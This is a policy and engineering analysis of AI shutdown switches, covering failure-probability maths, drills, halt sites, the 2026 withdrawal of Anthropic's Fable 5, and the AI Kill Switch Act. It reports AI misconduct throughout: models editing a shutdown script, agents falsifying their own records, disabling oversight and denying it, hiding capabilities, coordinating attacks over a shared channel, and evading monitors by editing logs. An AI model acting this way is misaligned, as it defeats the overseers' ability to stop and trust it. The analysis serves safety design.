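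The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), a guide from an industry body, shows how to calculate the probability of failure on demand. Some failures are obvious at once, but others stay hidden until the next proof test, which checks that the device performs its function. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of *λ* per year and engineers test the device every *T* years. When a test finds a failure, the device has on average been useless for half the interval since the last test, so the probability of failure on demand is about *λT*/2. If a switch has a hidden failure once in 50 years on average and is tested every year, it will fail on about 1 per cent of the occasions when someone needs it (0.02 × 1 ÷ 2). Testing it every six months would halve that probability.

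If a second switch failed independently of the first, both would be out of action on only 1 occasion in 10,000. But the 61508 Association warns that nobody can claim such independence in practice, because the two may fail from a common cause. A flood can disable both, and so can a technician who makes the same mistake on each. At Knight Capital, the surge of trades that staff needed to stop also slowed the screen they were using to watch it.

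Engineers allow for common causes with a number called the beta factor, *β*, which is the share of failures that disable every unit at once. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2024) treats that share as if there were only one unit, and the remaining failures as independent. If each of two switches has a probability *p* of failing on demand, the probability that both fail is then about

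[(1 − *β*)*p*]² + *βp*.

Choosing *β* takes some judgement. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of the Norwegian oil and gas industry, used about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six facilities and found higher values than many data sources give.

### An illustrative example with one switch and two

In an example with invented figures, a developer has a shutdown switch that fails 1 time in 100 and adds a second of the same quality. Ten per cent of each switch's failures have a common cause that disables both. The probability that both switches fail is (0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00108, or about 0.11 per cent. Common causes account for more than nine-tenths of that, but the second switch still reduces failures by a factor of about nine and raises the system one safety integrity level under IEC 61508.

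Now suppose that 5 per cent of the demands on the switches involve a system that resists. Half the time, such a system defeats whatever it faces, whether that is one switch or both. The overall probability of failure is

- with one switch: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45 per cent
- with two switches: 0.95 × 0.00108 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.6 per cent

When a small share of systems resist shutdown, the same purchase prevents only a quarter of the failures, and the pair of switches drops back to the lowest level.

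| Share of demands that involve a resisting system | One switch fails | Two switches fail | Failures prevented by the second switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.11% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.36% | 71% |
| 5% | 3.45% | 2.6% | 25% |

A tool's fault, like the one in Knight's router, is mostly independent of whether the switch works. A system that resists shutdown does so when somebody needs the switch, and it can affect every switch within its reach. In functional safety terms, the system itself becomes a common cause of failure. Even if the developer added ten more ordinary switches, the probability would not fall below 2.5 per cent, the contribution of the resisting systems alone.

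Making the switch harder to defeat achieves more than adding a second one. If a resisting system succeeded 1 time in 10 instead of half the time, a single switch would fail on 1.45 per cent of demands, a lower rate than for two ordinary switches together. A developer who expects only malfunctions should spend the money on a spare, but one who expects even occasional resistance should probably spend it putting the existing switch out of the system's reach.

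The example is harsh in assuming that a system able to defeat one switch can always defeat the other. If each attempt were a separate coin toss, two switches would fail on about 1.35 per cent of demands. A developer can make the switches more independent by using different kinds under the control of different people, such as a software command and a power cut that data centre staff carry out by hand. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential common cause of failure with any other layer. Two commands that travel over a network to which the agent has administrator access would not qualify.

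The calculation's method also fits hardware failures better than it fits AI systems resisting a switch. The 61508 Association assumes random hardware failures that occur at a constant rate, and the method in part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) covers common causes related to hardware. An AI system's success against a switch may change with each new model, the task and the information the system has about the switch, and measured rates of resistance differ widely between models. The example is therefore useful for comparing remedies, but its 2.6 per cent figure is not an estimate for any real developer.

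### What a passed drill shows

A law that requires developers to demonstrate a shutdown will normally lead to drills, in which staff stop a model that does nothing to prevent it. If the developer in the example runs 100 drills with both switches in place, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing them all. That chance would be the same even if a resisting system could defeat both switches every time, because the model in the drills doesn't resist. Passing every drill is therefore no evidence that the switches would work against a system that does.

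In functional safety terms, a shutdown drill with a cooperative model is an incomplete proof test, because it can't show whether the switch would work if a model interfered with it. The 61508 Association uses the word "residual" for failures that neither the proof test nor the device's own diagnostics can detect. Such a failure stays in the device until someone replaces the device or tests it more thoroughly. Replacing an AI model doesn't solve the problem, however, because the next model may be more capable of interfering with the switch.

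Drills are still worth running because they reveal expired passwords, unclear instructions and staff who don't know they are allowed to act, all of which would also ruin an attempt to stop a resisting system. But a developer worried about resistance also needs a test in which something tries to defeat the switch. The developer could run the model in an isolated copy of the real system and instruct it to keep itself running by any means available. This would measure the model's ability to resist shutdown, regardless of whether it would resist without the instruction.

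Even this test has a weakness, because a model may not show its full ability. Perez cites a demonstration in which researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Human security specialists with the same access as the agent should therefore attack the switch as well. If they can defeat it in an afternoon, the developer knows the switch is weak without having to interpret the model's behaviour.

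### Two design briefs compared

A designer's instructions would differ on more than testing. The table compares what a sensible developer would ask for in each case.

| | If the system only malfunctions | If the system may also resist | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Regular drills and proof tests | Attempts to defeat the switch in the middle of a task, repeated for each new model | Only the drills |
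| Speed | Fast enough to limit the damage | Also too fast for the system to react, and without notice | Mostly |
| Who can alter the mechanism | Authorised staff, with a second person checking | The same staff, through accounts and machines the system cannot reach | Partly |
| Copies outside the developer's control | A record of who holds them and a way to warn them | Security that prevents the system from making any | Partly |
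| Evidence for a halt | Alarms and logs, largely taken at face value | Records the system cannot edit, and a readiness to act on weaker signs | Partly |
| Safe state | An orderly wind-down, with backups for whatever depends on the system | The same, without the system's cooperation | Almost entirely |

Both developers want a fast halt, but they would judge its speed differently. A faulty trading program loses money at a fairly steady rate, so taking twice as long to halt it roughly doubles the damage. For a system that might resist, a halt may fail altogether if it takes longer than the system needs to notice it and copy a file or start another process. A warning such as "this machine will shut down in five minutes" helps an ordinary program save its work, but in Palisade's maths experiment, a warning of this kind gave the models their opportunity to edit the script.

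The two arguments differ less than they seem to over who can alter the shutdown mechanism, because people attack safety systems too. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A developer who regards AI only as a tool therefore already has good reason to keep the switch on separate machines and limit who can change it. The argument that treats AI as an agent adds a possible attacker that is already inside the developer's systems, often with passwords the developer gave it to do its job.

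Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Under either argument, the shutdown mechanism has to check who is giving the order and whether that person is allowed to give it. Perez argues that these checks and the halt itself should operate independently of the agent, so that it can neither decide whether it must obey a valid command nor disable whatever enforces the command. A company that expected only malfunctions might have let the agent check the name itself.

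The two developers would have different priorities for copies of a model running elsewhere. One who expects only malfunctions can still do some good after copies get out by warning customers about a dangerous fault, as a carmaker does in a recall. If a system might copy itself, there is no one to warn about those copies. Staff must therefore act before it does so, which makes the quality of their evidence more important.

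An AI that resists shutdown undermines ordinary safety practice most by tampering with the evidence its operators rely on. Industrial designers guard against broken detectors by installing several. In one arrangement that the 61508 Association analyses, a plant shuts down when two of three detectors signal danger, so a single broken detector can neither cause a false shutdown nor block a necessary one. If two wrongly indicate that conditions are safe, the third cannot trigger a shutdown. Three monitoring programs that all read a log the agent can edit give little more protection than one. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents inserted small false passages in their own records, and Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied it.

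Both arguments support some monitoring. An agent may go wrong gradually, through steps that each look reasonable, whether or not it is pursuing a goal. In a study Perez cites, a simple monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations with an average of 3.7 steps' warning, which could be enough to pause the agent and investigate. The developer should keep the monitor and its records where the agent cannot change them. This takes little work and also protects the records from an ordinary crash.

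The briefs agree most about the safe state. A water company's customers need water whatever made its software stop, and a queued payment does the same harm whether it was queued through a fault or as part of a plan. Perez points out that a clean stop has to close each of the agent's scheduled tasks and sent instructions in turn, much like the controlled stop that machine-builders call category 1. Designing for resistance changes only who closes them. A developer might ask a well-behaved agent to cancel its own scheduled tasks and write a note for its successor, but should leave that work to conventional software if the agent might use the time for something else.

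Most of the second brief would do no harm to a developer who turned out to need only the first. Independent controls and records that the agent cannot edit also help with faults. The exception is halting the agent instantly and without warning, which gives it the least opportunity to resist but can leave a database half-written or a patient's infusion pump without instructions. A developer can reduce this conflict by limiting in advance how much the agent can leave half-finished.

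### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies at least six places to act when shutting a system down. Different companies often control them, and Perez finds that a halt at any single one is incomplete.

| Where the halt takes effect | What it stops | What may continue | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
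| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent's use of a particular tool | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | The model, for its other users, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | Answers to all requests | The agent's program, with its requests to tools already issued | Model provider |
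| The computing hardware | Access to processors | Chips already in use, because export controls govern their purchase and not their operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The machines at that site | Whatever the agent has set in motion elsewhere | Utility or data centre |

The agent that is sending customers' files to an outside server keeps sending them after the model provider stops the model, because the program still has a list of 40 files to upload. The deployer cuts off the upload tool, but the developers wrote the program to retry after an error, so it sends the remaining files by email. The deployer then shuts down the program's server, and a controller restarts the program on another. Cutting the power would stop the machines at that site, but it might also corrupt the logs that investigators need to determine which files were sent.

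A program can have fallback routes even if the model has no goal, and an engineer who knew the program well could close them in a sensible order: first the interfaces, so that nothing more goes out, then the program and its controller, and finally the model. But if the model were choosing the routes, nobody could list them all in advance, and closing them one at a time would show the agent what was happening. A developer who takes resistance to shutdown seriously therefore has reason to act at several sites at once, even though a careful sequence would be safer for whatever depends on the agent.

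Laws give little help with either approach. Perez found no legal instrument that provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, the computing hardware or the power supply. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies the order in which a developer should apply its measures. Whether an agent has reached the safe state that the EU's AI Act requires depends on which sites were stopped and what was preserved at each.

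Acting at several sites requires several companies to cooperate, which can be difficult to arrange during an emergency. For example, containing the Conficker worm, which began to spread in November 2008, required antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that register internet addresses to work together. Perez quotes a participant from a later review who said the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left. Perez proposes that a plan for interrupting an agent should exist before anyone deploys the agent, and should bind every party whose help would be needed to halt it. Such a plan would be useful against a fault, and it may determine whether the halt works against a system that can exploit the gap between one company's action and the next.

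The break-in at Hugging Face revealed a site missing from the list of six, the shared channel that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages. Permanently closing this channel would not have stopped any individual agent, but it would probably have made their joint attack much harder.

Some researchers propose building a control into chips that lets them operate only while they hold an authorisation, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The chips would stop when the authorisation ran out, so nobody would have to send a stop command to a distant machine. This is one of the few ideas that could stop a stolen or escaped copy of a model whose location nobody knows, provided that it was running on such chips. It would not affect chips already in use without the control. Perez adds that its effectiveness depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. If that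 evidence comes from the agent's own records, the decision would still depend on the agent.

A halt at all six sites would still not recall a message or reverse a payment, so Perez proposes that the law also limit what an agent can make irreversible. A bank could hold a large transfer for an hour before settling it, a file system could keep deleted files recoverable, and a message could wait for release. In the bakery example, the mill could have held an order ten times the usual size until the bakery confirmed it. Because such delays are a nuisance, Perez would confine them to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. The delays work the same way whether the agent's action results from a mistake or from deliberate scheming, and they give a slow halt more time to succeed.

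People outside the companies that run an agent may control none of these sites. A website's owner who finds a malicious agent at work can try adding text to the page that tells it to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often such text halts web agents carrying out 550 harmful requests. The best of four methods stopped the agents at once in 47.1 per cent of cases on average and in 98 per cent with the most responsive agent, but in only 16.4 per cent when the agents had standing instructions to ignore such signals. It also cut the success rate of an agent doing legitimate work from 79 to 22 per cent. The method would probably stop fewer malicious agents in practice, because the benchmark ensured that every agent that had not already refused its task saw the text.

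A signal of this kind works only if the agent complies, so it is least reliable against agents that resist shutdown, which are the ones that matter most under the argument from resistance. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's machines in July either. It locked the intruders out of its own machines, which would have worked whether or not they were willing to leave.

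## The costs of a halt and the power to order one

Hugging Face lost nothing by locking out agents that had no right to be on its machines. Stopping a model that millions of people use causes far greater losses, and someone needs the authority to order it. Both problems arose in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

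Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use, so smaller AI programs called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked anything that looked like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made these classifiers overcautious, so they also blocked many harmless requests.

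At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using either model unless the department granted a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department gave no specific details of the danger. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

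The department had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' conflicting accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

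Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the tests are specific enough for others to repeat. The government has published neither its order nor its evidence, so outsiders cannot check its case in the same way.

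The legal basis was also open to dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a power to require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The department used both in a new way. It treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. The military-intelligence power concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from all countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

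Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

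Neither model hindered its withdrawal. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its users in an evening, and that the technical side of a halt may be the easy part. The parties argued about who could order the halt and what they had to prove first.

The halt was quick because Anthropic complied. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what officials could do if a company did not comply. It concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly enough, and that the realistic route would be through the courts. Cutting the power might not work anyway, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on their own backup supply.

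### Hospitals, firms and infrastructure that rely on the model

Fable 5 had been public for three days, so probably few customers depended on it for anything essential. Withdrawing a model that had run a bank's payments for a year would be much more disruptive. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) expects AI agents to become embedded in banking, power grids and water systems, and argues that a compulsory kill switch would build a point of failure into all of them.

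But these organisations can lose a model without any kill switch, through a software fault or a cut cable. In November, after a series of outages, the acting director of CISA, the agency through which the AI Kill Switch Act's orders would come, urged organisations to become more resilient whether or not an attack was to blame. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, reports that one of these outages had halted flights and that no cyberattack was tied to it. A hospital that could not treat patients during a government-ordered halt would have the same problem during an ordinary outage. Some hospital groups are already preparing by designing the off switch for an AI tool before they launch it, according to Bruce (2026) in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*.

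This reply is only partly right, because an outage usually lasts hours, while Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. Staff who can manage with paper records for an afternoon may not be able to for that long. An order to halt a widely used model could also affect every hospital at once, so none could send its patients to another.

Leaving aside possible harm to the AI system itself, the harm a halt causes depends on who relies on the system and for what. A pharmacy that loses its software has the same problem whether the software had a fault or was pursuing a goal. But a halt can do more harm if the system has goals, because a system that resists may have to be stopped abruptly and in several places. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) makes a similar point about an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing. Stopping it may take a combination of broad measures,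 whereas blocking an account would stop an ordinary criminal.

### Governments that misuse the power

Some people also suspected a political motive behind the June order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes the speculation that the government was targeting the company, and says the Commerce Department could end that speculation by publicly explaining what the threat was and what would remove it.

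None of this proves a political motive, since officials may simply have acted on a report they had received about one company's model. But a secret order based on disputed facts looks much the same whether the officials behind it are honest or vindictive, which is a good reason not to allow such orders.

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, draws the opposite conclusion from the critics. Lieu argues that the government already has the power to take a model offline, but had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that has no defined thresholds and no options short of a shutdown. A statute would at least provide a procedure. Anthropic's position is close to Lieu's, even though the company had just lost its best product. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

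Congressman Ted Lieu is right that a statute would be better than improvisation, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not have settled the June dispute. He announced the bill as a response to both the Anthropic case and the Hugging Face break-in. Yet it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after a covered incident, and the Amazon report probably did not describe one. Nobody had died, no model had interfered with a shutdown, and a model that finds flaws in code at a user's request is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. The House bill would not have prevented the order either, because it leaves export law as it is. An administration that could not meet the Act's conditions could still send another letter like the one of 12 June.

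Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that current proposals leave unclear who may order a halt, what it would stop and when it is justified. The Act names the Secretary as the person who may order one. It is weaker on when a halt is justified, because it sets no standard of evidence, and a company can appeal but must obey in the meantime. O'Grady likewise objects that CISA would have too much discretion, and adds that foreign governments will hesitate to run American agents that Washington can have switched off. The June order already gave them reason to hesitate without any new law, and a statute that allowed halts only on narrow grounds might worry them less than the present uncertainty does.

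Officials can abuse the power to halt a model whether or not it has goals, so this objection does not depend on the view that models have them. But officials can use that view as a convenient pretext. A company can produce its logs if an official says that its model has leaked hospital records, but it is hard to see what evidence it could offer if the official says that the model is concealing its intentions.

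### The switch as a target

O'Grady's main argument is that a compulsory kill switch is a backdoor, a security weakness that engineers build in on purpose and then have to defend forever. O'Grady compares it to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government a way in. The following year, researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit the same way in. O'Grady concedes that the analogy is limited, because a kill switch threatens the availability of a service rather than the secrecy of messages.

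More importantly, the Clipper Chip gave the government its own access, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the Secretary would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out. The text does not require a connection between the government and the company's machines. A company that hosts a model can already switch it off, so an intruder who takes over its administrators' accounts can do so today. The law would add some risk, because faster and better-organised controls are also more useful to an intruder, and staff who have practised obeying within minutes might obey a forged order. O'Grady's warning applies better to chips that stop working without a periodic authorisation, because anyone who blocked the authorisations could stop all of those chips at once.

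Whether or not AI systems have goals, a criminal or a hostile state might try to trigger the shutdown switch. A system that resists shutdown would instead try to disable it. Protecting against one threat can weaken protection against the other. For example, requiring two people to approve every halt prevents an intruder with one stolen password from causing an outage, but it also gives a system that notices the first approval time to act before the second.

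*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a group of lawyers and technologists, begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The piece dismisses such scenarios as science fiction and argues that a kill switch would not fix the problem anyway and would create new risks for infrastructure. It recommends that regulators instead require rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. The scenario is a strong objection to a switch on the same servers as the AI, though only if the AI interferes with its controls, and it does not apply to a switch the AI cannot reach. The recommended measures are all worth having, but testing did not catch the faults at Knight Capital or in GPT-4o, and being able to stop a system that has gone wrong is a large part of resilience.

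### Models that anyone can download

A halt does not stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, which was already the subject of the dispute over SB 1047. The June case strengthens this objection to halts, because one of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. A US government order could not withdraw a model like that, and an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to it the same evening.

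Lieu answers that the most capable models are the urgent problem. In an interview described in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he says one reason to act quickly is that advanced closed-weight models are already breaking into other companies' systems. Open-weight models are some months behind, so halting a hosted model can deny people its abilities until an open one catches up. Those months may be enough to fix the software that an attacker would exploit. But the halt gains nothing if the same ability is already available elsewhere, as Anthropic says of the June case.

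The objection is therefore strongest when the danger is misuse, because a criminal can switch to another model. It is weak when the danger is a malfunction. Disconnecting Knight's router would have saved Knight's money however many other routers were running on Wall Street. The same is true of a hosted agent that resists shutdown, since the purpose is to stop that agent, whatever similar models exist elsewhere. If models are agents, the harder case would be an open-weight model that itself pursued dangerous goals, because nobody could halt all its copies.

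### Acting earlier and on weaker evidence

Perez describes two ways in which people can misuse a stop button. The first is failing to press it in an emergency. Perez's example is an accident in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button beside them, and he died ten days later. The second mistake is pressing the button for no reason, which can injure everyone else on the escalator.

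For a system that only malfunctions, the rule from the Knight Capital case balances these mistakes: halt first if *p*, the chance that the alarm is real, times *ht*, the harm done during an investigation, exceeds *c*, the cost of the interruption. The agent picture adds another possible loss, because a system that could be stopped now may have put itself out of reach by the time the investigation ends. If the chance of this is *q* and the resulting harm is *H*, halting first is cheaper when

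*p* × (*ht* + *qH*) > *c*.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that investigating before halting would allow $100 million of harm if the alarm is real, and that a full withdrawal costs $50 million. If the system can only malfunction, the operator should halt first when the alarm is more likely than not to be real. Now suppose that, if the alarm is real, waiting carries a 1 in 10 chance of making the system unstoppable, and that it would then do $10 billion of damage. The probability of a real alarm needed to justify halting first falls from 50 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. Viewing the system as an agent with goals therefore justifies acting earlier and on weaker evidence, provided that a delay could make the system impossible to stop.

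At the lower threshold, officials would order about 21 needless withdrawals for each useful one. That would be worth it if the figures were right, but *q* and *H* are the most uncertain of them. If the damage were $1 billion, the threshold would be 25 per cent. If it were $1 trillion, the threshold would be about 0.05 per cent, or some 2,000 needless withdrawals for each useful one. Someone who assumes a large enough harm can therefore justify halting any system, harmless or dangerous, on almost no evidence.

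Someone convinced that a system is hiding its behaviour can treat a clean record as consistent with guilt, because a system that hides its behaviour may leave one. Nothing the developer shows will then count in the system's favour. The best protection against this error is to require some evidence about the particular system, such as an edited log, a disabled monitor or an attempt to copy its weights, before relying on the lower threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach. The Secretary could act against a system that had interfered with a shutdown or concealed an action even if it had harmed nobody, but would generally have to wait until other unintended conduct had caused serious harm.

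This argument cannot justify the June order. The government acted out of concern that people might misuse Fable 5, and nobody suggested that the model would be harder to withdraw a week later. The government therefore needed evidence that misuse would do serious harm in the meantime, and the existence of a bypass is poor evidence of that. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent every bypass, so a rule that one bypass justifies a recall would apply to every model on the market.

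Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By the company's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. Such a scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June. But developers should not be the only ones to apply it, since they have an interest in low scores. It also measures only misuse, so officials would need a different scale for systems that interfere with the controls placed on them.

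### Smaller measures and backups

If a halt costs less, officials can act on weaker evidence, and they don't first have to agree about what AI systems are. The table uses the same invented figures and the generous assumption that each measure would prevent all the harm.

| Measure | Cost | Act if the alarm is this likely to be real: malfunction only | The same, if waiting could make the system unstoppable |
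|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model from everyone | $50 million | 50% | 4.5% |
| Disable one capability | $5 million | 5% | 0.45% |
| Suspend the suspicious accounts | $500,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the alarm is real, the two sides will disagree about withdrawing the model but should agree about disabling the capability.

The idea of preparing a range of measures for use after release goes back at least to *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams. They proposed that developers prepare for dangers discovered once a model is in use, with responses ranging from restricting particular users, features or uses to shutting the model down. Developers would need to keep control of access, have a team with a plan for incidents, and warn customers that such restrictions might happen. The paper covers only models that people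 use through a developer's service, because a developer cannot restrict or halt downloaded copies.

The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same term in its "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Lieu describes the approach as restricting first and shutting down only if nothing less will work, but the text does not require the Secretary to try a restriction first.

A narrower measure was available in June. Anthropic already had classifiers that could block a type of request and pass it to a weaker model, and a new classifier eventually resolved the dispute. Export law works by nationality, but the danger came from a prompting technique that Americans could use as easily as anyone else. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that anyone ordering a halt first identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would work, and who controls that measure. If the department had done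 so, it could have demanded a block on the technique and perhaps restricted cybersecurity requests until the block was ready.

Small measures are less suitable for a system that resists, because each one gives it more time and may warn it. A sensible plan would start with restrictions when the evidence points to a fault or misuse, and go directly to a full halt when the system has already interfered with its controls.

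Backups reduce the disruption from any halt, including a mistaken one. The Act mentions earlier versions of the model as one kind of backup. An earlier version is convenient, as it was for Anthropic's customers in June, but it may share the fault that caused the halt, or the company's whole service may be down. A hospital is safer if its backup is a second supplier or a simpler program, and if staff occasionally practise using that backup.

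### Conditions for restarting

Anthropic's models returned only after a repair, tests by government researchers and a period of limited access. Perez calls this a structured reopening. The AI Kill Switch Act neglects reopening, as do most provisions on stopping AI. It does not specify when an order ends or what the company must show to end it.

This gap makes every mistaken halt more harmful, and it lets an official punish a company simply by never being satisfied. A law could make an emergency order lapse after, say, two weeks unless the government renewed it on published evidence. It could also require the order to state what would be enough for a restart, and allow low-risk uses to resume first.

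A halt over an ordinary fault can end once the developer has reproduced the fault, repaired it and shown that it no longer occurs. If the system has resisted a shutdown, good behaviour in a later test is weaker evidence, because the system may behave differently when it detects a test. Nobody can prove, before a release or after a halt, that a system will never resist, so officials would do better to set conditions on the controls around it, such as fewer permissions, records it cannot edit and a switch that human attackers have failed to defeat. A developer can meet those conditions, and an inspector can check them, without establishing what the system's goals are.

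## Whether a halting requirement is justified under uncertainty about agency

Legislators have to vote on halting requirements before anyone has settled whether AI systems pursue goals. One argument for supporting such a requirement is that the answer doesn't matter. It has four premises:

1. The requirement reduces harm if AI systems are tools.
2. It also reduces harm if they resist being stopped.
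3. Its cost is acceptable in both cases.
4. It does not displace something better.

Decision theorists say that an option "dominates" if it is the better choice however the facts turn out. If all four premises are true, a halting requirement dominates, so somebody who accepts them can support it without deciding how likely resistance is. The argument can fail if the requirement changes people's behaviour.

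### An illustrative calculation

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will need to halt a model, and that a successful halt averts a harm of 100. The switch works 99 per cent of the time on a tool and 50 per cent of the time on a system that resists, and it costs 2 to build and maintain. The net benefit of having it is

- with a tool: 0.2 × 100 × 0.99 − 2 = 17.8
- with a resisting system: 0.2 × 100 × 0.5 − 2 = 8

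The requirement pays either way. It would pay even if the switch stopped a resisting system only slightly more than 1 time in 10.

Now suppose that false confidence in the switch adds 12 of harm if the system resists. The benefit in that case becomes −4. If *r* is the probability that the system resists, the requirement pays on average only if

17.8(1 − *r*) − 4*r* > 0,

which means that *r* must be below about 0.82. Somebody who puts the chance of resistance at 50 per cent should still support the requirement, but somebody who puts it at 90 per cent should oppose it. The likelihood of resistance therefore matters after all, and the people most worried about resistance have the most reason to reject a weak switch.

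The headline of the Washington Examiner piece goes further and claims that a kill switch will cause doomsday. For the requirement to be harmful even if the AI is only a tool, the switch would have to add more than 17.8 of harm, which is nearly as much as the 20 expected without a switch.

### False assurance

A switch can add harm by making people less careful. A developer that trusts its switch might release a model sooner, give it more access or watch it less closely. Economists call this risk compensation. In the example, if the system resists and less care raises the chance of needing a halt from 20 to 44 per cent, the expected harm rises by 12. Without a switch, the expected harm is 20. With one, it is 0.44 × 100 × 0.5 = 22, and the switch itself adds 2, so the total is 24, which is 4 worse than having no switch.

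If the model is a tool, the same loss of caution reduces the benefit only from 17.8 to 17.6, because the developer is right to trust a switch that nearly always works.

Leaving aside what the switch costs, a switch that fails with probability *f* does more good than harm unless people respond by taking more than 1/*f* times the risk. If it fails half the time, doubling the risk cancels its benefit. If it fails 1 time in 100, people could take almost a hundred times the risk and still face less expected harm than without it. The size of the harm cancels out of the comparison, so higher stakes do not make an unreliable switch any more worthwhile.

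We can only guess how much less careful AI developers would become, but the public has already heard some misleading assurances. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump on stopping dangerous robots: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." But Axios explains that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them, and that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The company promises that the kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". That may be true of the agents its customers run today, but a customer who treated it as a guarantee about every future agent would be taking the risk in the example.

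One remedy is to require a better switch. Suppose a hardened switch costs 5 instead of 2 and stops a resisting system 90 per cent of the time. The table shows each switch's net benefit if developers stay as careful as before, and if they become careless enough to raise the chance of needing a halt to 44 per cent.

| Switch | Developers' caution | Tool | Resisting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 17.8 | 8 |
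| Ordinary | Reduced | 17.6 | −4 |
| Hardened | Unchanged | 14.8 | 13 |
| Hardened | Reduced | 14.6 | 10.6 |

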